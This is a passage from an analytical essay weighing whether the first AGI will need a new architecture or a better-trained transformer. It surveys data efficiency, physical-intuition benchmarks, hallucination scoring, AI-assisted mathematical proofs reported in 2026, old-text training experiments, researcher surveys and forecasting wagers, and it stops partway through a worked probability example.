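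Rich Sutton's position is closer to the explanatory-design view in that it calls for a new design, though not for built-in explanations. In the summary accompanying Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), the interviewer describes the best case for this position, which is that LLMs can't learn on the job, so continual learning will require a new architecture however large they become, and that architecture would make a separate training phase unnecessary. The experiment by Tandon and colleagues weakens the first half of this argument, because a nearly standard transformer learned while running, at least for the length of one text.

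### How much experience does a system need?

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a person needs to learn a language. The comparison is partly unfair, because Qwen3 also learned more than a hundred languages and far more facts than any person knows. Language models can also learn from only a few examples when those examples are in the prompt.

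Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap reveals a basic weakness. He said in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but may have a less successful career than a more naturally talented student who practises for only 100 hours.

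One reply is that evolution did most of a person's training in advance. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. Evolution can't explain why people learn mathematics and programming so quickly, because both are too recent. He concludes that people have a better way of learning in general. He therefore places the weakness in the learning method, and he has not said publicly whether fixing it would take a different network. He said he had ideas about it that he couldn't discuss.

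Lake and colleagues' explanation is that people start with useful assumptions about objects and agents, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses come more from design than from training. AXIOM's fast learning on simple games supports this explanation, but only for tasks where those assumptions fit.

Standard training also wastes data, because developers have had more text than computation and usually train on most of it only once or a few times. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train models when computation is unlimited but text is scarce. Using 200 million tokens, they trained ordinary transformers on the same text repeatedly, combined the predictions of several models, and applied weight decay about 30 times as strong as usual. They estimated that this method could match standard training on 5.17 times as much data. A single smaller model trained to imitate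 the group kept much of the benefit.

So training alone can make a transformer several times as efficient with data. That is still far short of human efficiency, although the experiment changed only a few parts of the training method. Results from BabyLM, a contest for models trained on no more than 100 million words, suggest that the rest of the gap has more than one cause. The best entries in 2024 changed the data, the objective or the architecture, and entries that used more computation generally did better.

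### Physical intuition

Meta's IntPhys 2 test shows short videos and asks whether they are physically possible. In an impossible one, an object might pass behind a screen and never come out. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people get nearly every answer right. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance. Hendrycks and colleagues require more than 85 per cent.

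LeCun blames the practice of predicting tokens or pixels and wants systems that predict abstract descriptions. Khoja and Hiscott think that general improvements in vision may be enough. They note that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text, so some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures to see the puzzle correctly. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC puzzles without changing their logic made models much worse at them, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

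A study by Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta in early 2025 gives more direct evidence about the cause. They measured video models' prediction errors on impossible events in the original, easier IntPhys test. V-JEPA, an earlier version of V-JEPA 2, picked out the impossible video about 98 per cent of the time, while a model that predicted pixels was close to chance. Even versions of V-JEPA trained on a week of video did better than chance.

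Both models were transformers, so the difference probably came mainly from what they learned to predict, although their training videos also differed. This supports LeCun's criticism of pixel prediction, but not the claim that physical intuition needs parts built to represent objects. It also doesn't settle the harder case of IntPhys 2, a test Meta released alongside V-JEPA 2. Meta reported that video models generally scored at or near chance on it.

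### Unfamiliar situations

A reliable system should recognise when it doesn't know something. SimpleQA tests this by asking about obscure facts without letting the model search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues require that a model give wrong answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to more than 30 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer.

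Adam Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, blamed the scoring in 2025. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20 per cent sure then expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead cost 3 points, the expected score would be:

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

Answering would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 75 per cent sure. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The two models had about the same knowledge, so the large fall in errors probably came from training GPT-5-thinking-mini to decline more often.

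Declining to answer is no help when the task is to work out something new. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, say that models can learn a task if someone builds a suitable training environment for it, but have a hard time with tasks they haven't trained on. Their proposed remedy is a growing series of text games, each chosen by a score:

(q·d + b·p)/l

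Here q is how much a new game improves play on earlier ones, d is how different its skills are, b is how much it helps on outside tests, and l is the length of its code. The number p sets how much the outside tests count. A short game that teaches something new and useful therefore comes first. They assume such a series could teach general skills, but the proposal needs no new kind of network.

Anil, Tworek's co-founder, blames the design instead. He sees long written reasoning as an inefficient way to make up for the transformer's fixed number of layers.

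Scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose so quickly that neither training nor design looks like a permanent barrier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. After reviewing 160 replays, ARC Prize listed "true local effect, false world model" among the common failures. For example, a model might correctly notice what one button did but misunderstand how the game worked. Later the same year, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's design, so nobody outside the company can say whether training alone produced the improvement.

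## Can systems of the current kind produce new explanations?

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are new to GPT-6 Astra, but a person has already written them down. Scientists often have to explain things that nobody has explained before, without knowing whether a simple answer exists. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that no amount of extrapolating from data can produce it.

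### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch believes AGI is possible. In the 1980s he argued from quantum theory that a universal computer could simulate any physical system. Since a brain is a physical system, some program must be able to do what it does. But in *Creative blocks* (*Aeon Magazine*, 2012), he said nobody yet knew how to write that program. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes his claim that the field had made no progress in six decades.

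One of his examples is the calendar. For most of his life, every year he had seen began with "19". Someone who only extended that pattern would have expected the year after 1999 to begin with "19" too. Nobody was surprised when it didn't, because people understood how the calendar worked. They could also say that the next years beginning with "19" were 17,000 years away.

He also argues that programmers cannot test a program's ability to produce new explanations the way they test a temperature converter, against a list of correct answers. If they listed in advance the acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, none of those explanations would be new.

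This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, and a program can check a proof that was not built into it.

The argument from the calendar rests on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists guess their theories and use evidence only to test them. Deutsch (2019) still defends this view in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. The two lamps support it to some extent, since no record of them can reveal whether there is a wire. But to show that an LLM can't produce new explanations, Deutsch also needs the premise that a system trained on data can only extrapolate from it. That premise is doubtful. The small network that learned clock arithmetic turned a list of sums into a general method. A language model can also produce thousands of guesses and let software reject the bad ones, which looks a lot like conjecture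 and testing. Deutsch himself thinks that evolution creates knowledge through blind variation and selection. A reader's comment in a discussion of *Creative blocks* makes a related objection, that creativity must itself involve some kind of search.

Deutsch still holds to his conclusion. According to the summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and the two are opposites as computer programs. An ordinary program is good if it does what its makers wanted, but Deutsch thinks an AGI would have to be free to want something else.

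### What would change his mind

On 24 September 2025, Deutsch joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video from Oxford while Altman was on stage in Berlin, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics, and could tell the story of how it did so (Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*).

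The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* reports that Deutsch agreed this would convince him, provided the model could explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. He said that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that science begins with seeing a problem. If someone told a model to find a theory of quantum gravity and it found a correct one, it would therefore meet only part of his condition.

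### Proof, discovery and explanation

In 2026, AI systems produced many results that specialists had wanted for years, though they have not solved quantum gravity. These results are easier to compare with Deutsch's claim if we separate three achievements that often occur together.

Add up the odd numbers in order and the totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16. Noticing that these are all squares is a discovery. A proof shows that the pattern never fails. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n² when n is 1, and if it is n² for some n, then adding the next odd number gives:

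n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

That settles the matter, but it may not leave anyone feeling that they understand it. To explain it, we can draw a square of dots and wrap an L-shaped layer around two of its sides to make a larger square. Each new layer has two more dots than the last, so adding the odd numbers in order makes larger and larger squares. The picture also suggests what to try with cubes.

Computers can now check proofs very reliably. Software for the programming language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. It can't check that the statement being proved is the one people cared about, and it doesn't measure how much anyone will learn from the proof.

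### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system found a shrinking vortex that does so while a smooth force pushes on the fluid.

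A much simpler equation shows why the force has to be smooth. The speed v = 1/(1 − t) grows at the rate v² and becomes infinite at t = 1. If the law of motion is "rate of change = v + force", the force must be v² − v, which also becomes infinite, so the infinite speed is simply the result of an infinite force. If the law is "rate of change = v² + force", the speed can become infinite even when the force is zero. In the real problem, several terms of the equations have to become enormous and cancel almost exactly, so that the force stays smooth.

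Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already devised a way to build such flows from an infinite series of layers, but the force was no longer smooth when they combined the layers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this strategy, as did a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Both teams seem to have found a way past this obstacle for the equations they studied. This was an important step that experts had failed to find, but the main idea already existed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

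People also steered the search. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began the work after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The company gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when a related problem was solved, and passed the best insights between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours.

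Most mathematicians who have commented believe the result because the Lean code runs, but few have learned much from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the 166-page paper (NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In October, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code and the paper do not contain the same proof. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after publication and at least two years of scrutiny (TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*). OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

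In October OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Next Web reported that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. A specialist who spent a week on each would need about 14 years to read them all, so Lean will check most of them long before any person judges whether the ideas are new.

### Riemann and Yang–Mills

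The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. He chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted in a footnote that his summary of those parts might make no sense (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*).

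Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it, but the newspaper's later article says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the real hypothesis. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

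Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would bring. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, followed a similar pattern. In October the company announced that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November, though they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning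 fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished this half by the 1990s. He expects the second half, for which no such groundwork exists, to take much longer. If he is right, current systems are very strong at completing a known research programme, but much less is known about how well they do without one.

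### A conjecture about quantum computers

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers are not exponentially faster on typical, patternless input, at least when speed is measured by how often the computer has to look at its data. They turned this into the conjecture that if a low-degree polynomial's value varies enough as its inputs change, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it.

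An election in which 10,001 voters each toss a coin illustrates what the conjecture rules out. The average vote is a polynomial of very low degree. Each voter has little influence on it, but it usually varies by only about half a percentage point. The winner varies as much as possible, and each voter still decides the result only about 0.8 per cent of the time, but no low-degree polynomial can calculate the winner. According to the conjecture, any low-degree polynomial that varies as much as the winner must have at least one input with more than a tiny influence. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial whose degree is at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the data. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could therefore keep reading the most influential input until little uncertainty about the answer remained.

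On 6 November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing. Its employee David Turturean had built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, which UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies as Claude Fable 5.2. He gave the system the problem, and it had a complete proof on the third day. The proof extends earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and its key step is a new inequality derived from a special pairing of binary inputs (Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026)).

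Two independent versions of Lean accepted the four main theorems. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), PSI acknowledges that a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, and that one theorem depends on an earlier result that nobody has put into Lean. No journal had reviewed the proof when PSI announced it. Aaronson has since said that he believes the proof but doesn't fully understand it.

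### Finding something nobody had seen

Other results count more clearly as discoveries. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A three-by-three grid has 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that arrangements based on grids were close to the best possible for large n. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, a field with little apparent connection to the question. *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order* says that Anthropic's Mythos could also solve the problem, sometimes with a different argument, and that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine other open problems posed by Erdős. Konstantin Kakaes reports in Quanta that a language model also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, something mathematicians had sought since 1947.

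Physicists had worked out complicated formulas for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 simplified these formulas and guessed from the pattern a formula for any number of gluons, which a second OpenAI model proved (Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026)). The computer scientist Donald Knuth, as quoted by Willison (2026), said that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem about paths through a network that he had been working on for several weeks. Claude found a way to construct the paths by experimenting with programs, and Knuth proved that it works for every odd size.

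A model's contribution is harder to establish outside mathematics. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that researchers in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said they had shared their findings with Claude. If the model drew on what they told it, part of the discovery was theirs. There is a similar doubt about Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the rival team's work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from that team's use of its products helped improve its models.

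| Result | Who posed the problem | Who or what checked the answer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | The Clay Institute, from an older question | Lean | A missing step in an existing strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann | Lean, with conflicting reports of outside checks | Key steps in an approach that Alpöge chose |
| Yang–Mills, first half | The Clay Institute | Lean and five physicists | An extension of Balaban's methods |
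| Quantum conjecture | Aaronson and Ambainis | Lean, and four Stanford researchers according to PSI | An inequality, added to earlier work |
| Unit distances | Erdős | Outside mathematicians | A known theory applied in an unexpected place |
| Gluon formula | Physicists | A second model and the physicists | A general formula guessed from special cases |

As far as readers of their output can tell, none of these systems has introduced a concept comparable to gravity or natural selection. In December 2026 TheZvi mentioned an OpenAI paper that might be an exception, because it seemed to build a theory instead of solving an existing problem. Critics disputed this, saying the paper should have cited earlier work.

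### Training a model on old text

A model's originality is hard to judge when its training data includes almost everything people have written. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

An ordinary model can still use its knowledge of later events when told to forget them. In 2024 Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa asked Llama 2 to predict the risks companies would face, based on conference calls from late 2019, and its answers sometimes mentioned Covid-19. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text. In December 2025 a group led from the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights each and cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946.

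In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on about 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Some later knowledge still got into the model, and an earlier version's answers included information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Libraries misdate some documents, and old books often have modern introductions. If only one token in 10,000 came from such material, the training data would still contain 26 million modern tokens, or a couple of hundred books' worth. The researchers also used a modern model to grade talkie's answers when they trained it to hold conversations, and a smaller version started answering in lists, as modern models do.

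Talkie could learn a little Python, a language released in 1991, from examples in its prompt. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That shows some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but writing this decoder is much simpler than devising a scientific theory.

Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's idea by training a model of about 3 billion weights on text from before 1900. When he gave it the results of famous experiments, it sometimes answered that light comes in definite amounts of energy, which Einstein proposed in 1905. Hla considered the model too small for real reasoning, and a few striking sentences among many answers are weak evidence. He also chose which experiments to show it, whereas much of the work in 1905 was realising that those results belonged together.

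The choice of year matters for the same reason. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that gravity bends light. A model with Hassabis's cut-off could be trained on the papers containing both ideas. It would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which was extremely hard, but it could start from Einstein's ideas.

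A failure would be hard to interpret too. Qwen3 learned from nearly 140 times as much text as talkie, so an old-text model may fail simply because it is weak. A clean success would be much more informative, but no experiment has produced one.

### Do people do anything different?

Defenders of current systems can reply that people recombine existing ideas too. Charles Darwin took from Thomas Malthus the idea that populations outgrow their food supply, and from animal breeders the idea that choosing the parents changes the breed. He concluded that when more animals are born than can survive, hardship determines which ones become parents. Alfred Russel Wallace had also read Malthus and reached the same theory independently. On 23 July 2026, two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum encryption about three hours apart, and both credited the same AI model with the central idea (UCSB's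 *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*).

This reply seems right, since Darwin's explanation was also a new combination of existing ideas, but it doesn't address Deutsch's point about choosing problems. Einstein is a better example of that than Darwin, because naturalists already considered the origin of species a great mystery. Einstein opened his 1905 paper on relativity with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving the magnet past the coil produces the same current as moving the coil past the magnet. The physics of the time predicted both correctly, so a system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had nothing to correct. But physicists explained the two cases quite differently, and Einstein thought there should be a single explanation.

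In every case in the table, people supplied the problem, and most of the problems were already famous. That is partly because companies wanted results that everyone would recognise, so it doesn't show that the models can't choose their own problems. The agents presumably chose many smaller questions along the way. But reinforcement learning on set problems gives a model no reward for abandoning its task when it notices a more interesting problem. Developers could try to reward good questions, although specialists might take years to decide which questions were good. Deutsch would object that the developers were still choosing the model's motivation.

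## What do researchers expect, and what observations would decide the question?

Many AI researchers share Deutsch's doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, though usually for different reasons. But most surveys and forecasts are about something slightly different from the design of the first AGI.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a study of the future of AI research. On the question about AGI, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

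About two thirds of the sample worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, so the companies that train the largest models had little weight in the results. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied systems. The 76 per cent is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475. They answered before GPT-5 came out.

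We can't count the 76 per cent as supporters of an explanatory design. The question was only about scaling, so someone who expects a new training method to solve continual learning could answer "unlikely" and still hold the training view. The question also covered every current approach, although The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Prominent sceptics differ too. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else.

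Another question, which came closer to that view, was about the minimum share of symbolic techniques, such as logic and explicit rules, that human-level reasoning would need. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least half, including 24.8 per cent who said at least three quarters. But it's unclear how to measure such a share. A language model that sends its proofs to the proof checker Lean might be half symbolic or hardly symbolic, depending on whether we count lines of code or computation.

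The study's chapter on robots also includes an argument for systems that can test causal models by acting in the world, but that argument is mainly about experience, which is part of training.

### Will the current approach last?

Google DeepMind plans its safety research on the assumption that today's approach will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the "current paradigm continuation assumption". DeepMind makes this assumption partly because it wants safety measures that it could put in place at any time. It accepts that a paradigm shift would prove the assumption wrong. It expects learning and search to remain key components, so a network that replaced attention with another learned operation might still fit the assumption.

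Steven Byrnes expects a different paradigm, although he estimates that design changes since the transformer have played a small role in past progress. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he predicts that AI far beyond human ability will come from "brain-like AGI", not from scaled-up LLMs. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance see LLMs as on a continuous path to such systems. He says many of them agree, when asked directly, that the methods could change, but answer every other question as if they won't.

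Byrnes also expects little warning. He guesses that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader objects that a weaker version would come first and that developers would combine it with LLMs. Another argues that evolution built the brain through many steps that were each useful, so a partial copy should be useful too. A third replies that someone who copies a steam engine part by part may find that nothing works until the last part is in place. If Byrnes is right, we might see no sign of the new design until shortly before it succeeds.

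Alexander estimates how soon a new design might arrive with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. The transformer was nine years old in 2026. If 2026 is a random moment in its reign, there is a 25 per cent chance that we are in the last quarter, with at most three years left. More generally, the chance that its reign ends within s years is:

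P = s/(9 + s)

The answer therefore depends on when AGI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, says that prediction markets and models based on computing trends point to the 2030s. The latest large expert survey it cites gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. By the formula, the probability that a successor to the transformer arrives before AGI is 25 per cent if AGI comes in 2029, 50 per cent if in 2035 and 70 per cent if in 2047.

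These figures are very rough, because they rest on one design and one starting date. They also exclude the time it takes to adopt a new design. Alexander himself doubts that leading companies will risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. The first AGI could therefore be a transformer even if a better design exists.

Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes Sam Altman as betting that a new architecture is still to be found and will be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. The comparison suggests that the new architecture would also be a statistical learner, as transformers and LSTMs are.

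### Four predictions that have come due

Nobody can yet score the forecasts about AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a weakness of the whole field. Some narrower predictions can now be scored.

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because it is so obvious. He said even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. LeCun's wider doubts about models' physical understanding have more support, since video models still did little better than chance on the IntPhys 2 benchmark in 2025.

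In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of competition problems on which their best language model scored 6.9 per cent. They calculated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40 per cent, and concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent with 540 billion weights. Google had trained an ordinary transformer further on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and taken the most common of its many answers to each problem. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but the methods that worked didn't require a new model design.

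Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person within two years, and that the main limits were the supply of chips and electricity. That didn't happen, and in the first half of 2026 leading models still scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

Dario Amodei made a more modest and more accurate prediction in August 2023, when he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person during an hour's conversation. This was roughly right for text. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute chats in which a judge talked to a person and a model, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. But an hour is too short to reveal a weakness in storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

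These four examples were chosen with hindsight, so they can't show which side forecasts better. They do suggest being equally cautious about claims that a particular task is beyond language models and about predicted dates for general intelligence. None of them tested whether a different design would have succeeded sooner.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made a public bet about model design. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet that it wouldn't.

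Rush explained his side of the bet to the Stanford linguist Chris Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. He was interested in S4, a state space model, which carries information forward in a running state much as a recurrent network does. But he already expected to lose the bet. He reasoned that training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky designs, and chip makers then build hardware for the design everyone uses. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

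Even then, Rush wasn't sure what would count. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which produce their output by gradually removing noise, Rush said he and Frankle would have to discuss a model that consisted mostly of transformer blocks. A trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the same bet, later reported that Rush would count a mixture-of-experts model if its experts were transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids with recurrent layers, but the bet's wording doesn't settle whether they would count.

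Hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers, have since become the hardest case to judge. Nathan Lambert writes in *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the first wave, in late 2023, disappointed when developers made the models larger, but that the approach now seems to be spreading everywhere at once. Raschka notes in *Hybrid Attention* that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers, which are state space models like S4. The idea Rush bet on has reached widely used models, though usually combined with attention.

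A stricter definition can still leave the answer unclear. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 51 per cent in February 2026, requires attention to do more than half of the mixing of information between tokens. Linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, counts as attention, but recurrence doesn't. Some layers fit both descriptions because the same calculation can be written either way, including 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3. All 93 qualify if those 69 are called linear attention, but only 24, or 26 per cent, qualify if they are called recurrent. In unclear cases, the market goes by how the developers describe the model, so two companies could build the same network and get opposite answers by describing it differently.

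The wager was still open in late 2026, with Frankle the favourite. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave his side a 98 per cent chance in October 2025, although there were only 19 of them. Manifold traders gave it 64 per cent in April 2026. Uncertainty about hybrids may partly explain the gap between these two versions of the same question. One Manifold trader had stopped betting on Rush because he expected researchers to neglect new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning. The wager is also hard to judge because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs.

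### What would favour each view?

Observations would be more useful as evidence if the views implied different results. The table includes the possibility of a new design that is still a statistical learner.

| Observation | Training view | New statistical design | Explanatory-design view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matched comparison at large scale | Well-tuned standard models keep up | Another learner predicts data clearly better | A design with parts for causes does better when conditions change |
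| A scaling law for a new design | About as steep as the transformer's | Steeper for predicting text | Steeper for tasks under changed conditions |
| Disclosure of a leading system's structure | A transformer or close relative | A different core operation | Parts that build and test causal models |
| Recovery of a law under changed conditions | Standard networks succeed after better training | A new learner succeeds without built-in causes | Only designs built around mechanisms succeed reliably |
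| Learning that lasts for months | A standard network manages it with new training | It takes a new kind of memory | It takes a growing store of explanations or programs |

A matched comparison requires both designs to have the same data and amount of computation, and equally careful tuning. Published comparisons often don't meet these conditions. Raschka gives the example of Ling 2.5, a hybrid whose developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens. That figure covers the complete models and the software that runs them, so it can't show how much the new attention layers contributed.

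Detecting a steeper scaling law requires tests at several sizes, because the advantage would be small at first. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the retro transformer's avoidable error fell as computation to the power −0.089. If a new design's error fell with an exponent of −0.1, its advantage, measured in computation saved, would grow as computation to the power 0.1/0.089 − 1, or about 0.12. A tenfold increase in computation would multiply the advantage by only 1.3, and a thousandfold increase would multiply it by 2.3.

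The easiest evidence to obtain would be a disclosure from OpenAI, which already knows GPT-6 Astra's design. If Astra were an ordinary transformer, training and the harness would explain its success on ARC-AGI-3. If its design were unusual, only an ablation could show whether that contributed to the result.

The test of a recovered law should use one that no book contains. Researchers could simulate planets under a force proportional to 1/r^1.5 instead of Newton's 1/r², and train a model only on orbits of roughly the same size. They would then ask about a planet four times as far from its sun. For a circular orbit:

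v²/r = G·M/r^1.5, so T = 2πr/v = 2π·r^1.25/√(G·M)

The year should therefore be 4^1.25, or about 5.7, times as long. A model that applies Newton's law from memory would answer 8. If a standard network trained on varied worlds of this kind regularly gave correct answers like 5.7 in new ones, it would succeed where the earlier orbit network failed, and that would be strong evidence for the training view. If ordinary networks kept failing as they grew, and a design built around mechanisms succeeded with the same data, the explanatory-design view would gain a lot of support.

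To test lasting learning, researchers could place an agent in one workplace for six months without saved notes, then measure what it had learned and what it had forgotten. They would have to decide beforehand whether a layer that updates its own table counts as a new structure.

### How far should one result move us?

Suppose Maria thinks the first AGI is equally likely to have a standard design or a new one. An independent group then reports a new design whose advantage over the transformer grows across a thousandfold range of computation. She thinks such a report had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the first AGI will have a new design. She puts the chance at 15 per cent if it will have a standard one, because a better design might be found too late to be used in the first AGI.

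New: 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30

Standard: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075

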